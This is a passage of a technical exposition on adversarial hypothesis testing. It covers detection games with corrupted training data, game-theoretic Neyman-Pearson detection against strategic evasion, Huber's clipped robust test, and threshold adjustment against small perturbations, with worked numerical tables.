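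If the corrupted share is below the blinding level, the attacker also has to alter the test sequence. The security margin is then the smallest distortion per symbol that brings P_Y within ε/(1 − ε) of P_X for addition, or within 2ε for replacement. In the two-symbol example, the margin is 0.4 − ε/(1 − ε) for addition and 0.4 − 2ε for replacement, and it is zero once the corrupted share reaches the blinding level.

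| Corrupted share ε | Security margin, symbols added | Security margin, symbols replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 28.6% | 0 | 0 |

Replacing a tenth of the training data thus halves the number of test symbols that the attacker has to change, from 40% to 20%.

### Why replacement is stronger

Each replacement has the same effect as one deletion and one addition. In the example, the attacker could blind the defender by adding 40 zeros to the 100 genuine symbols, deleting 40 of the ones, or replacing only 20 ones with zeros. Barni and Tondi do not analyse pure deletion, but the number is also 40 because deleting 40 ones leaves 30 of each symbol, and so does deleting 40 zeros from a sequence with 30 ones and 70 zeros.

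Even a defender who could spot the fakes would be worse off after replacement than after addition. Discarding the fakes would leave a clean sample in the addition game, but in the replacement game it would leave 50 ones and 30 zeros, which is 62.5% ones instead of 70%. Selective deletion of calibration examples causes the same problem.

Barni and Tondi describe the two games as very similar when ε is small, and note that the gap is widest when ε is about 30%. That is true of the absolute difference, but relative to the share of the data the attacker controls, replacement is almost twice as powerful as addition when ε is small. By replacing samples, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can disguise a source that differs from X by 2 percentage points, compared with about 1 point by adding samples.

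When half of the training data is corrupted, both games have the same outcome, and the attacker wins with any source. The attacker makes the corrupted half look like typical output from Y and leaves the other half looking like X. The defender knows that half the data is genuine but cannot tell which half, so a test that reliably accepts X must also accept Y. The attacker needs to corrupt this much data only when the two sources have no symbols in common.

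### What the guarantee depends on

All these results describe very long sequences. In the test for clean training data, the correction subtracted from λ is the size of the alphabet times log₂((n + 1)(N + 1))/n. With a two-symbol alphabet, λ = 0.1 and equally long test and training sequences, the correction exceeds λ when the sequences have fewer than 336 symbols, so the test accepts nothing and R0 is 100%. For longer sequences, the proof still allows R0 to exceed 2^(−λn) by a factor that grows as a power of n.

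To make the limit hold at a particular length, a defender can add the correction to λ instead of subtracting it. By the same counting of types, R0 is then at most 2^(−λn) at every length. With 1,000 symbols in each sequence, this raises the acceptance threshold from 0.1 to 0.14, which lets more altered sequences pass. The umbrella algorithm's binomial formula avoids this kind of loose bound but requires a clean calibration sample.

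The theory also requires a finite alphabet and independent symbols. A defender can make the alphabet finite by sorting continuous measurements into bins, which loses some information. Independence is harder to achieve, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph or words in an email depend on one another. Barni and Tondi suggest extending the games to continuous sources and to some sources with memory.

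The attacker in these games also does not alter test sequences that come from X. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) lets the attacker alter sequences from both classes, with a separate distortion limit for each. It finds that the indistinguishability region is the same whether the defender limits false positives or uses a Bayesian criterion that combines both kinds of error.

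The false-positive guarantee also depends on the defender's assumed value of ε. Overstating ε reduces detection but does not break the limit, the opposite of what happens with Yao and colleagues' correction for random label noise. Understating ε can push the false-positive rate far above the limit. Suppose the defender allows for 10% fakes, but the attacker adds enough zeros to make up 20% of the training data. When λ is close to zero, the defender then accepts only sources with between 51.1% and 62.2% ones. X is outside that range, so R0 approaches 100% as the sequences get longer.

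## An intruder who rewrites messages: evasion as a game

Barni and Tondi's attacker can change at most a fixed share of the symbols. A real intruder can often change as much as they like, but each change may make the attack less effective. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A game-theoretic analysis of adversarial classification*, argue that a defender must account for this trade-off. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, build it into a game by penalizing the attacker for distortion. A detector that ignores the attacker keeps its false-positive rate at α but catches fewer attacks. One that accounts for the attacker can catch more at the same false-positive rate, but in their model its constraint limits a quantity other than the false-positive rate.

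### The price of distortion

Class 0 consists of messages from normal users and class 1 of messages from abnormal ones, such as intruders. The attacker sits between the users and the detector, knows each user's type, and decides what to pass on. Let f0 and f1 be the densities of the original messages in the two classes, and g0 and g1 the densities after the attacker has rewritten them. The attacker chooses g0 and g1 to minimise

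detection rate + λ × D(g1‖f1) + λ × D(g0‖f0)

D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, now with natural logarithms. D(g1‖f1) grows as the attacker sends more messages that abnormal users would rarely send. The weight λ sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for this distortion, and is unrelated to the error exponent λ of the previous section.

This penalty depends only on the resulting mix of messages, so two ways of rewriting that produce the same mix incur the same penalty, even if one changes individual messages far more than the other. The penalty therefore suits an attacker who fears a monitor of traffic statistics better than one who fears that editing malware will break it.

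### The passive detector

The passive detector applies the NP oracle's rule for f0 and f1, as if nobody had altered the messages. The attacker knows this rule and moves first.

Rewriting normal messages would cost something and would not lower the detection rate, so the attacker leaves them alone. R0 therefore stays at α.

Abnormal messages in the flagged region all count equally against the attacker, so changing their relative frequencies would add cost for no benefit. The same is true of the accepted region. The attacker therefore has only one number to choose, the share d of abnormal messages that end up in the flagged region. If that share was originally P, the total cost is

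d + λ × [d ln(d/P) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − P))]

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d/(1 − d) = e^(−1/λ) × P/(1 − P)

The attacker multiplies the odds of detection by e^(−1/λ). Hu and colleagues state this result in terms of densities. The attacker multiplies f1 by e^(−1/λ) in the flagged region, then scales the whole density up so that it integrates to one.

In the running example, the NP oracle detects 64% of class 1, or odds of 1.77. At λ = 1, multiplying these odds by the factor of 0.37 lowers detection to 39%. Detection falls to 19% at λ = 0.5 and to about 1% at λ = 0.2. To restore 64% detection, the user would have to accept an R0 of 15% at λ = 1 or 30% at λ = 0.5.

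### The anticipating detector

Hu and colleagues designed their second detector, which they call proactive, on the assumption that someone may be rewriting messages. They model the contest between detector and attacker as a signalling game, in which one player has private information (here, the user's type) and sends a message, and the other player acts on the message alone.

The detector starts from the class proportions and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that a message m came from a normal user:

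P(normal | m) = P(class 0) g0(m) / [P(class 0) g0(m) + P(class 1) g1(m)]

It flags the message if this posterior probability is below a limit γ. That is the same as requiring g1(m)/g0(m) to exceed

β = [P(class 0)/P(class 1)] × (1/γ − 1)

Because the test uses the rewritten densities, the attacker can't evade detection just by emptying the old flagged region. The displaced abnormal messages would pile up elsewhere, and the detector would start flagging them there.

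In Hu and colleagues' equilibrium, the attacker makes many messages ambiguous instead. The original likelihood ratio f1/f0 sorts messages into three regions:

- Below 1/ζ, the detector accepts the message.
- Between 1/ζ and e^(1/λ)/ζ lies the uncertainty region, where the attacker sets g1 equal to β × g0, so that the evidence just fails to justify a flag.
- Above e^(1/λ)/ζ, the detector flags the message. The attacker thins out abnormal messages here by the factor e^(−1/λ), as before, but doesn't try to make the rest ambiguous.

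The constant ζ makes both rewritten densities integrate to one. Within the uncertainty region, both densities are proportional to f1^(β/(1+β)) × f0^(1/(1+β)), a weighted geometric average of the originals. The region widens as the distortion penalty λ falls: its upper edge is 2.7 times its lower edge at λ = 1 and 7.4 times at λ = 0.5. With no penalty and β at least 1, the attacker can make every message ambiguous, and the detector flags nothing. An infinite penalty leads the attacker to leave all messages unchanged.

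### Comparing the operating curves

An equilibrium operating curve plots the detection rate against R0 as the detector's threshold varies, with both players at equilibrium. Hu and colleagues find that the anticipating detector's curve lies above the passive detector's and below the curve for honest messages.

Their formulas show where the advantage comes from. If both detectors flag the same region, the attacker facing the anticipating detector also moves normal messages into the uncertainty region to provide cover. Some of these come from the flagged region, so R0 falls. The attacker also moves abnormal messages out of the uncertainty region, and some of these end up in the flagged region, so detection rises. The next table applies the formulas to the running example, with both detectors flagging scores above 1.645.

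| Price of distortion λ | R0, passive | Detection, passive | R0, anticipating | Detection, anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% | 4.9% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 19% | 4.3% | 24% |

The gain is modest, and both detectors are a long way from the 64% that the oracle achieves on honest messages.

Even this gain depends on the assumption that the attacker commits to a way of rewriting messages and the detector knows what it is. Hu and colleagues' derivation lets the attacker account for how the flagged region moves when the distributions change, which makes sense under that assumption, but a real detector sees only the messages. If the flagged region were fixed, the attacker would do better to leave normal messages alone, as with the passive detector.

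Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, studied a related game between a sender and a receiver. They started with a case where the two have the same aims and beliefs, and found that the equilibrium was robust to slight changes in these only if the sender did not commit to a strategy.

Without commitment, Hu and colleagues' game also has an equilibrium in which the attacker leaves normal messages alone. Class 0 then keeps its original distribution, which makes R0 easier to calculate. In this equilibrium, the detector flags messages in the uncertainty region with a probability that rises from 0 at the lower edge to 1 at the upper edge.

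### A limit on a different probability

Hu and colleagues use the same symbol for both detectors' limits and describe both as limits on the false-alarm rate. But γ limits the chance that a particular flagged message is normal. Unlike the false-positive rate, this chance depends on how common abnormal messages are.

The two are connected. Every flagged message has g1 greater than β × g0, and summing over the flagged region shows that the detection rate is at least β × R0. Therefore

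R0 ≤ [γ/(1 − γ)] × [P(class 1)/P(class 0)] × detection rate

Hu and colleagues set γ equal to α, which makes the first factor α/(1 − α). The second factor reintroduces the class proportions, which the NP objective was designed to avoid. In the running example, where γ is 5% throughout, the effect is large even with no attacker.

| Share of class 1 | R0 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 6% |
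| 50% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 73% |

The rule matches the NP oracle for α = 5% only if class 1 makes up about 84% of messages. When abnormal messages are rare, it detects almost nothing. When they are very common, it breaks the 5% false-positive limit even if no one has altered a normal message. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the network with crude attacks. A detector that updated its class proportions would then lower its threshold and flag more normal users.

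The anticipating detector can therefore do worse than the passive one at the same nominal limit, even though its operating curve is higher. With equal classes, λ = 1 and γ = 5%, it has an R0 of 0.2% and detects 8% of class 1, while the passive detector with α = 5% detects 39%. To flag scores above 1.645, as in the earlier comparison, the anticipating detector would need a γ of 29% at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 0.5.

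A user may still want a posterior limit. An analyst who has to investigate every alert may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the share of normal users who are flagged. An NP classifier limits the second quantity, the false-positive rate on class 0.

### A game with a true false-positive limit

A game can include the attacker's costs and still keep the limit on false positives. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the defender can use any test whose false-positive rate on normal data is at most α. The attacker chooses a distribution from a permitted set, at a cost that depends on the choice, and draws n independent observations from it. Neither player needs to know how common attacks are. Since normal data always come from the same known distribution, the false-positive rate R0 stays within α whatever the attacker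 does.

The attacker may choose at random among several distributions. The defender's equilibrium strategy is then the Neyman-Pearson test between normal data and the attacker's mixture of those distributions. If there are only two symbols, the defender counts one of them and flags counts above a cutoff. This test is best whichever distribution the attacker chooses.

As n grows, the attacker settles on q*, the distribution that takes the least effort to produce. Long sequences give the attacker away in any case, so a better disguise is no longer worth the extra effort. The miss rate falls roughly as e^(−n × D(p‖q*)), where p is the distribution of normal data. This is the same rate as in an ordinary test of p against q* with no strategic attacker.

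The result depends on the strong assumption that the attacker can't choose p or anything too close to it. An attacker who could copy normal behaviour exactly would escape detection with probability 1 − α at any sequence length. If escaping detection for certain is worth 1 and α = 5%, copying normal behaviour would be worthwhile whenever its extra cost over the lowest-cost attack was below 0.95.

### Log-ins on a simulated Air Force network

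Hu and colleagues tested their detectors on 25,193 connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 data. The data come from a project in which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a US Air Force local network and added attacks to its traffic. Of the selected records, 11,743 (47%) are intrusions.

The detectors use only one feature of each record, whether the log-in succeeded. Log-ins failed in 97% of abnormal connections and 29% of normal ones. (One passage of the paper swaps these rates, but the counts confirm the order given here.) The attacker intercepts the records and falsifies the log-in result.

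The anticipating detector's operating curve was above the passive detector's and, in most places, above that of a robust detector. The robust detector is designed for the worst case when each density can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.3 times its nominal value. As λ rose, the anticipating detector's curve approached the one for honest log-ins. The size of the differences on the real data is unclear because the caption to the curves gives two conflicting sets of failure rates and penalties.

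The posterior limit also causes a problem here. To illustrate the attacker's strategies, Hu and colleagues set β to 6.533, which corresponds to a γ of about 15%. But a failed log-in is only 3.3 times as likely to come from an abnormal connection as from a normal one, so there is a 26% chance that it is normal. The anticipating detector would therefore flag nothing, even if every record were unaltered, and the attacker would have no reason to falsify any. An NP test with α = 15% would flag about half of the failed log-ins at random and catch about half of the intrusions.

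The 47% share of intrusions also reflects how the dataset was built. If 1% of a network's connections were abnormal and the failure rates were the same, 97% of failed log-ins would come from normal connections. The detector could then flag failed log-ins only if the posterior limit were extremely loose, while the NP test would not change.

### Many messages from the same user

A detector gains evidence with each message a user sends. Hu and colleagues simulated 15 messages from one user, whose type stayed the same. For both detectors, the detection rate approached 100% and the false-positive rate approached zero, though more slowly than with honest messages. The passive detector's detection rate rose slowly, and the anticipating detector's false-positive rate fell slowly. In a separate run of 20 stages, the attacker's rewritten distributions kept moving closer to the originals.

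That is encouraging for the defender, but it assumes a short-sighted attacker. Hu and colleagues model both players as optimising each stage as if the game began there, so the attacker never gives up an immediate gain to avoid suspicion later.

A patient attacker could do much better. In one of the two sets of values in the caption, log-ins fail 70% of the time for abnormal users and 30% for normal ones, and λ is 0.75. Rewriting abnormal log-ins so that exactly 30% of them fail has a relative entropy of 0.34, so the attacker's penalty is about 0.25 per message, compared with nearly 1 per message for being detected almost every time. The patient attacker would therefore copy normal users from the start, and the defender could not tell the two apart from any number of messages.

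### If the attacker also wants false alarms

Hu and colleagues say that their attacker cares about missed detections rather than false alarms. The passive detector's R0 stays at α only because of this. But some intruders want false alarms. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* mentions overstimulation attacks, in which someone floods an intrusion detector with synthetic traffic to cause a denial of service.

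Suppose the attacker values a rise in the false-positive rate as much as an equal fall in the detection rate. The earlier derivation then applies to normal messages with the sign reversed. The attacker moves them into the flagged region until

R0/(1 − R0) = e^(1/λ) × α/(1 − α)

With α = 5%, R0 rises to 12.5% at λ = 1 and to 28% at λ = 0.5.

A defender who knows λ can compensate with a stricter threshold. At λ = 1, a threshold that only 1.9% of the original normal messages exceed would keep R0 at 5% after the attack. Evasion already lowers detection from 64% to 39%, and the stricter threshold would lower it to 25%. At λ = 0.5, the corresponding threshold would lower detection from 19% to 6%. If λ is lower than the defender believes, R0 still exceeds the limit.

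The anticipating detector's bound on R0 would still hold under this change of motive, because it follows from the flagging rule rather than from the attacker's aims. But the bound requires knowing the rewritten distributions of both classes.

Under the hard distortion limits in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, the defender must keep R0 within its limit for the worst permitted attack on class 0. The defender has to accept more sequences to guard against that attack, whether or not it happens, so what the attacker actually does to class 0 doesn't affect the miss rate.

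If the distortion measure is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the miss exponent with this precaution is the same as if the attacker left class 0 alone and could distort class 1 by the sum of the two limits. For example, if the attacker may change 10% of the symbols in each class, the probability of missing class 1 falls at the same exponential rate as if the attacker could change 20% of the symbols in class 1 alone.

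## Huber's clipped test: allowing for a contaminated share of the data

Hu and colleagues' detectors depend on the attacker's aims and on how heavily distortion is penalized. In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a test that needs only an upper limit on the share of the data an attacker can corrupt. It replaces each class distribution with a set of distributions and requires the false-positive limit to hold for every distribution in the class 0 set. This requirement is hard and sometimes impossible to meet when the test decides from a single observation. It becomes much easier to meet with several observations per decision, as long as the test limits the influence of each one.

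### Sets in place of distributions

The class 0 set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) f0 + ε h

where f0 is the ordinary class 0 density, ε is the contamination rate and h can be any distribution. An observation from such a mixture is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from h, which the attacker chooses. The class 1 set has the same form, with f1 in place of f0. The user wants the test with the highest worst-case detection rate over the class 1 set, among all tests with R0 ≤ α for every member of the class 0 set.

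In this model, the attacker can replace only randomly selected observations. Huber also solved a version in which the attacker chooses which ones to replace, so the distribution can move by up to ε in total variation, the distance written d in Barni and Tondi's games. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog extend the theory to selective censoring, in which the attacker can only delete observations (*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, 2026).

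The user knows f0 and f1 in all three versions, and the corruption affects only the observations to be classified. Barni and Tondi's attacker also corrupts the training sequence.

### The floor for a single observation

Suppose a rule always flags some particular input. The attacker can make h produce nothing else, so the rule flags every replaced item as well as its usual share of genuine ones. Its worst-case false-positive rate is therefore

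(1 − ε) R0 + ε

where R0 is the rate on unaltered data. This is never below ε, so a rule of this kind cannot meet a limit stricter than ε. To meet a limit α above ε, the rate on unaltered data must be at most (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

In the running example with α = 5%, if a user ignores 3% contamination and keeps the oracle's threshold of 1.645, the worst-case false-positive rate is 7.9%. The next table shows the changes needed to bring it back to 5%.

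| What the attacker can do to 3% of class 0 | Worst-case rate | R0 allowed on unaltered data | Threshold | Detection of unaltered class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R0 | 5% | 1.645 | 64% |
| Delete items of its choice | R0/0.97 | 4.85% | 1.66 | 63% |
| Replace a random 3% | 0.97 R0 + 0.03 | 2.06% | 2.04 | 48% |
| Replace items of its choice | R0 + 0.03 | 2% | 2.05 | 48% |

Deletion does little harm here because it can only increase the existing false positives' share of the remaining data. Replacement creates new false positives, and guarding against it lowers detection by 16 percentage points even if there is no attack. If the attacker also replaces a random 3% of class 1, detection falls from 48% to 47%.

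A user who doesn't know f0 can get the same protection from the umbrella algorithm if the calibration sample is clean. Lowering the algorithm's false-positive limit from 5% to 2.06% allows for 3% of later class 0 items to be fakes. With δ = 0.05, this increases the smallest usable calibration sample from 59 examples to 144.

### The least favourable pair

Huber's solution picks one distribution from each set, chosen so that the two are as hard to tell apart as possible. Statisticians call them the least favourable pair. Let ℓ(x) = f1(x)/f0(x) be the ordinary likelihood ratio, and let a and b be a lower and an upper clipping point. The least favourable densities are

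g0(x) = (1 − ε) f0(x) if ℓ(x) < b, and (1 − ε) f1(x)/b otherwise

g1(x) = (1 − ε) f1(x) if ℓ(x) > a, and (1 − ε) a f0(x) otherwise

Dividing g1 by g0 gives the original ratio between a and b, the constant a below that range and the constant b above it. In other words, the robust test uses a clipped likelihood ratio. The clipping points follow from the requirement that each density integrates to one. For b, this means

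P1(ℓ > b)/b − P0(ℓ > b) = ε/(1 − ε)

where P0 and P1 are probabilities under the unaltered classes. In the running example with ε = 3%, b is 9.4, which corresponds to a score of 2.12. By symmetry, a is 1/9.4, or 0.11, at a score of −0.12.

The pair is least favourable because all of g0's fake observations fall where the ratio is at least b. Any threshold on the clipped ratio below b flags all of them, so g0's false-positive rate is the worst case, (1 − ε)R0 + ε. At thresholds of b or more, the clipped test flags nothing. So no other member of the class 0 set has a higher false-positive rate than g0 at any threshold. Similarly, no member of the class 1 set has a lower detection rate than g1.

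The robust problem thus reduces to an ordinary Neyman-Pearson problem between g0 and g1. Any test that keeps its false-positive rate within the limit across the whole class 0 set also does so on g0, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma it cannot detect g1 more often than the clipped test does. Since g1 is the class 1 distribution that the clipped test detects least often, no such test has a higher worst-case detection rate.

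This argument works for any α because the inequalities hold at every threshold. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, uses these inequalities to define a robust test for one observation, and proves that if such a test exists, the same pair of distributions is least favourable for every sample size. Gül's criterion is an average of the two error rates weighted by the class proportions, but a user with a fixed limit on the false-positive rate can use the same pair.

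Gül also allows different contamination rates for the two classes in the total-variation version. In the running example, if the attacker can replace 3% of each class, the clipping points are 0.11 and 9.0. If the attacker can alter only class 0, they are 0.006 and 9.6. The lower clip almost disappears because the attacker can no longer make class 1 data look like class 0, so an observation that looks strongly like class 0 is reliable evidence for class 0.

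Some sets have no least favourable pair of this kind. One example is the set of all distributions within a given relative entropy of f0, the measure Hu and colleagues used for their attacker's penalty. For this set, a robust test exists only in the limit of large samples. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (Gül, 2026) derives Neyman-Pearson versions of this test. Their false-positive rate eventually falls below any chosen level as the sample grows, but the theory does not give how large a sample this takes.

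For a single observation, clipping matters only if the false-positive limit is strict. At α = 5%, the threshold of 2.04 lies below the upper clipping point of 2.12, so the clipped and ordinary ratios lead to the same decisions. Flagging everything above 2.12 has a worst-case false-positive rate of 4.6%. To meet a stricter limit, the optimal test flags only a random fraction of those items. At α = 2%, which is below ε, it flags 43% of them and detects 19% of unaltered class 1 items. Random flagging can keep the worst-case rate below ε because no input is certain to raise a false alarm, but an attacker who can submit the same item repeatedly will soon trigger one.

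### Several observations per decision

A detector often sees several observations before it decides, such as a series of messages from one user. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and compares the total with a threshold. In the running example, the logarithm at score x is 2x − 2, so a typical class 0 observation contributes −2. A fake observation at 12 contributes 22, which cancels eleven typical ones. A single fake observation with a high enough score can outweigh any number of genuine ones.

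More data therefore makes the ordinary test easier to attack, because one replaced observation is enough to force a false positive and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. If the attacker can replace each observation with probability 3%, the chance of replacing at least one is 26% for ten observations and 95% for a hundred.

With Huber's clipping, no observation can contribute more than ln 9.4, or 2.24. Unaltered class 0 observations contribute −1.33 on average after clipping, so about two of them offset the worst possible fake.

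The floor on the false-positive rate also falls quickly with more observations. If a rule flags a user only when two observations both look like class 1, the floor is ε², or 0.09%, because the attacker must fake both to be sure of a false alarm. To meet a limit of 1%, the rule can require both scores to be above 1.46. It then detects at least 47% of class 1 users, even if the attacker also contaminates class 1. With a single observation, the best guaranteed detection at that limit is 9%, and reaching it requires random flagging.

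A simple version of the test for larger samples counts the scores above 1, the midpoint between the classes. This is an extreme form of clipping, since each observation contributes only a yes or a no. With 3% contamination, a class 0 observation scores above 1 with probability at most 0.184, and a class 1 observation does so with probability at least 0.816. The binomial distribution gives the worst-case error rates. The cutoffs in the table are the lowest that keep the false-positive rate within a 1% limit.

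| Observations | Scores above 1 needed to flag | Worst-case R0 | Guaranteed detection | Worst-case R0 of the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.6% | 54% | at least 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5% | 77% | at least 14% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.4% | 98% | at least 26% |

Huber's clipped test with a limit of 1% guarantees at least as much detection, because it is optimal for every sample size.

More observations help only if the two sets do not overlap. If some distribution belongs to both, no test can determine which class produced it, so a limit of α on false positives also limits the worst-case detection rate to α. The sets overlap when d, the total variation distance between f0 and f1, is at most ε/(1 − ε). Barni and Tondi's condition for added fakes has the same form. In the running example, d is 0.68, so the sets do not overlap until contamination reaches 41%.

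These guarantees still hold when the attacker adapts as the data arrive. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses the distribution of each observation after seeing the earlier ones. If every choice stays within the class 0 set, the chance of a score above 1 is at most 0.184 for each observation, whatever came before, so the binomial calculation still holds.

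Managoli and Prabhakaran themselves study detectors that can remember only which of S states they are in. Their result limits the larger of the two long-run error rates instead of fixing α. When a least favourable pair exists, the lowest achievable value is

1/(1 + (b/a)^((S−1)/2))

where a and b are the smallest and largest values of the clipped ratio. The theorem covers finite alphabets, so the running example first needs its scores sorted into bins that respect the clipping points. The minimum error is then 9.6% with two states and 1.1% with three, however many observations arrive.

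### If the contamination rate is too low

When α is fixed and the sample is large, the worst-case R0 is very sensitive to the assumed value of ε. Suppose the counting test's cutoff is set to make R0 5% at 3% contamination, but the true rate is 4%. The worst-case R0 is then about 16% with 1,000 observations and 69% with 10,000. As the sample grows, the cutoff moves closer, relative to the sample size, to the average count for 3% contamination, and eventually falls below the average count for 4%.

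The remedy is to use only part of the limit. With 1,000 observations, a cutoff at half the sample makes both error rates tiny at 3% contamination and leaves a wide margin for error in ε.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that clipped tests can fail even when they give equal weight to both errors. Their example has three symbols. One makes up a small share 2ε of class 0 and never occurs in class 1, and the other two are almost equally common in both classes. An attacker who can replace a share ε of each class can make the rare symbol equally common in both, which destroys its value as evidence. A test designed for slightly less contamination still treats the symbol as a sign of class 0. If ε is small enough, this mistake eventually outweighs the evidence from the other two symbols, and the miss rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. If the attacker deletes data instead of replacing it,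 the false-positive rate approaches 100%.

In the same example, a small increase in contamination can sharply raise the sample size needed, which Vallinayagam and colleagues define as the smallest number of observations at which the two worst-case error rates add up to at most 10%. The sample size is roughly proportional to 1/ε if the attacker can replace a share ε/2 of the data, but to 1/ε² if the attacker can replace a share ε. The increase is large only when the symbol is very rare. Based on the distance measure that determines the sample size, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 for ε = 1% and about 43 for ε = 0.01%.

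### Attackers who see the whole sample first

The attackers considered so far cannot see future observations. An adaptive attacker sees the complete sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it. An oblivious attacker must choose the contaminated distribution without seeing the sample. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the sample size needed against an adaptive attacker is at most a constant multiple of the size needed against an oblivious attacker with a slightly higher contamination rate. The constant does not depend on the two distributions.

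The simplest version of their proof uses a clipped test built for an oblivious attacker with contamination 2ε. An adaptive attacker with contamination ε can replace at most nε of the n observations, and clipping ensures that each replacement changes the total by at most ln b − ln a. The worst oblivious attacker replaces about 2nε observations, and each replacement changes the total by that maximum. With probability at least 1 − e^(−nε/4), it replaces at least nε observations and so does at least as much damage as the adaptive attacker could. A test that works against the oblivious attacker therefore also works against the adaptive one.

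Vallinayagam and colleagues apply this argument to their limit on the sum of the errors, but it holds for any threshold. The false-positive rate under an adaptive attacker is at most the worst-case rate at contamination 2ε plus e^(−nε/4). With ε = 3%, the extra term is 5% for 400 observations, which uses up the whole of a 5% limit. For 1,000 observations it is less than 0.1%. A user can then keep R0 within 5% against an adaptive attacker by designing the test for 6% contamination and a limit of 4.9%.

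In small samples, an oblivious attacker can do more damage than an adaptive one. Suppose a counting test flags a sample of ten observations when at least six score above 1, and the contamination rate is 10%. An adaptive attacker who can replace exactly one observation raises R0 from 0.2% to 1.3%. An oblivious attacker who can replace each observation with probability 10% raises it to 1.7%, because they can sometimes replace two or more.

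### Abstaining when the data look altered

A detector could also abstain when the data appears to have been tampered with. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) gives the example of semi-autonomous vehicles, which can hand control to a human. In the paper's model, a wrong decision is always an error, but abstaining is an error only if nobody has altered the data. This gives four error rates, two for each class.

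Their detector uses the sample's type, which is the share of each symbol in the sample. It assigns the sample to class 0 if the type's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the class 0 distribution is below a set limit, and to class 1 if its divergence from the class 1 distribution is below a second limit. It abstains if neither condition holds. The user must choose the limits so that no type can satisfy both conditions.

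This differs from Rava and Gang's abstaining classifier, which leaves ambiguous items undecided. Suppose ones make up 10% of class 0 and 90% of class 1, and both limits are 0.1. The detector assigns the sample to class 1 when between about 77% and 99% of its symbols are ones. It abstains when all of them are ones, because such a sample is very unlike class 0 but also too unusual for class 1.

Managoli and colleagues calculate how fast each error rate falls as the sample grows. Like Barni and Tondi, they set an exponent for each error instead of a fixed α. For the distributions and limits above, the table gives the exponent of the probability that an attacked class 0 sample is assigned to class 1.

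| What the attacker can replace | Error exponent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.82 |
| A random 10% of the sample | 1.53 |
| Any 10%, chosen after seeing the sample | 1.37 |
| Each observation with probability 10% | 1.14 |

The last attacker does best here for the same reason as in the ten-observation example. By luck it may be able to replace far more than 10% of the sample, which is more likely than the unusual class 0 samples that the other attackers need. When the observations the attacker can replace are selected at random, as in the second and fourth rows, seeing the sample before choosing the replacements does not change the exponent.

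Once the user has fixed the error rates on unaltered data, the same detector achieves the best error exponents for altered data from both classes. But none of the four error rates includes abstentions under attack, so the detector offers little protection against an attacker who only wants to stop it from deciding. In the example, replacing about 13% of a typical class 0 sample with ones is enough to make the detector abstain.

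## Small changes to every input: moving the threshold and adding noise

Huber's test assumes that most observations are genuine, but some attackers can alter every input slightly, for instance by changing the pixels of an image too little for a person to notice. If the user can work out how much such a change can raise a score, they can restore the limit on false positives by raising the threshold. Otherwise, adding random noise to each input bounds the effect of small changes on any classifier. Both defences lower the detection rate, and neither protects against an attacker who makes larger changes than the user planned for.

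### How far the threshold has to move

Suppose the attacker knows the classifier and can move each input by a distance of at most r. The worst-case false-positive rate is the probability that a class 0 input is already in the flagged region or that the attacker can move it there. The user wants this rate, not just R0 on unaltered data, to be at most α.

In the running example, the attacker can push an input over a threshold t if its score is above t − r. Since 5% of class 0 scores exceed 1.645 before the attack, the threshold has to be 1.645 + r to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. If the attacker also lowers class 1 scores by r to evade detection, the detection rate at this threshold is Φ(0.355 − 2r), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

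| Perturbation size r | Worst-case R0 at the old threshold | New threshold | Detection, unaltered class 1 | Detection, evading class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.645 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 8.2% | 1.895 | 54% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 2.145 | 44% | 26% |
| 1 | 26% | 2.645 | 26% | 5% |

No other rule that meets the limit can guarantee a higher detection rate. The attacker could raise every class 0 score by r and lower every class 1 score by r, so the user would have to distinguish N(r,1) from N(2 − r,1). The NP oracle for that pair is a threshold at 1.645 + r. When r reaches 1, both distributions are N(1,1), and the detector catches only 5% of the altered class 1 inputs, no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

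### Calibrating at the worst score

The umbrella algorithm can find this threshold without knowing the class 0 distribution. The user replaces each calibration score with the highest score of any input within distance r of that example, sorts these worst-case scores, and uses the one at the usual rank as the threshold. The worst-case scores of the calibration examples and of later class 0 items are independent draws from one distribution, so the binomial formula still applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can push at most a share α of class 0 over the threshold. Later class 0 items need to follow the calibration distribution only before the attacker alters them.

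For a neural network, finding the highest score near an example is a hard optimisation problem, so running an attack algorithm on each calibration example gives a high score but perhaps not the highest. Suppose r is 0.5 in the running example and the user's search finds increases of only 0.4. The threshold is then 2.045, and an attacker with a better search can raise the false-positive rate to 6.1%.

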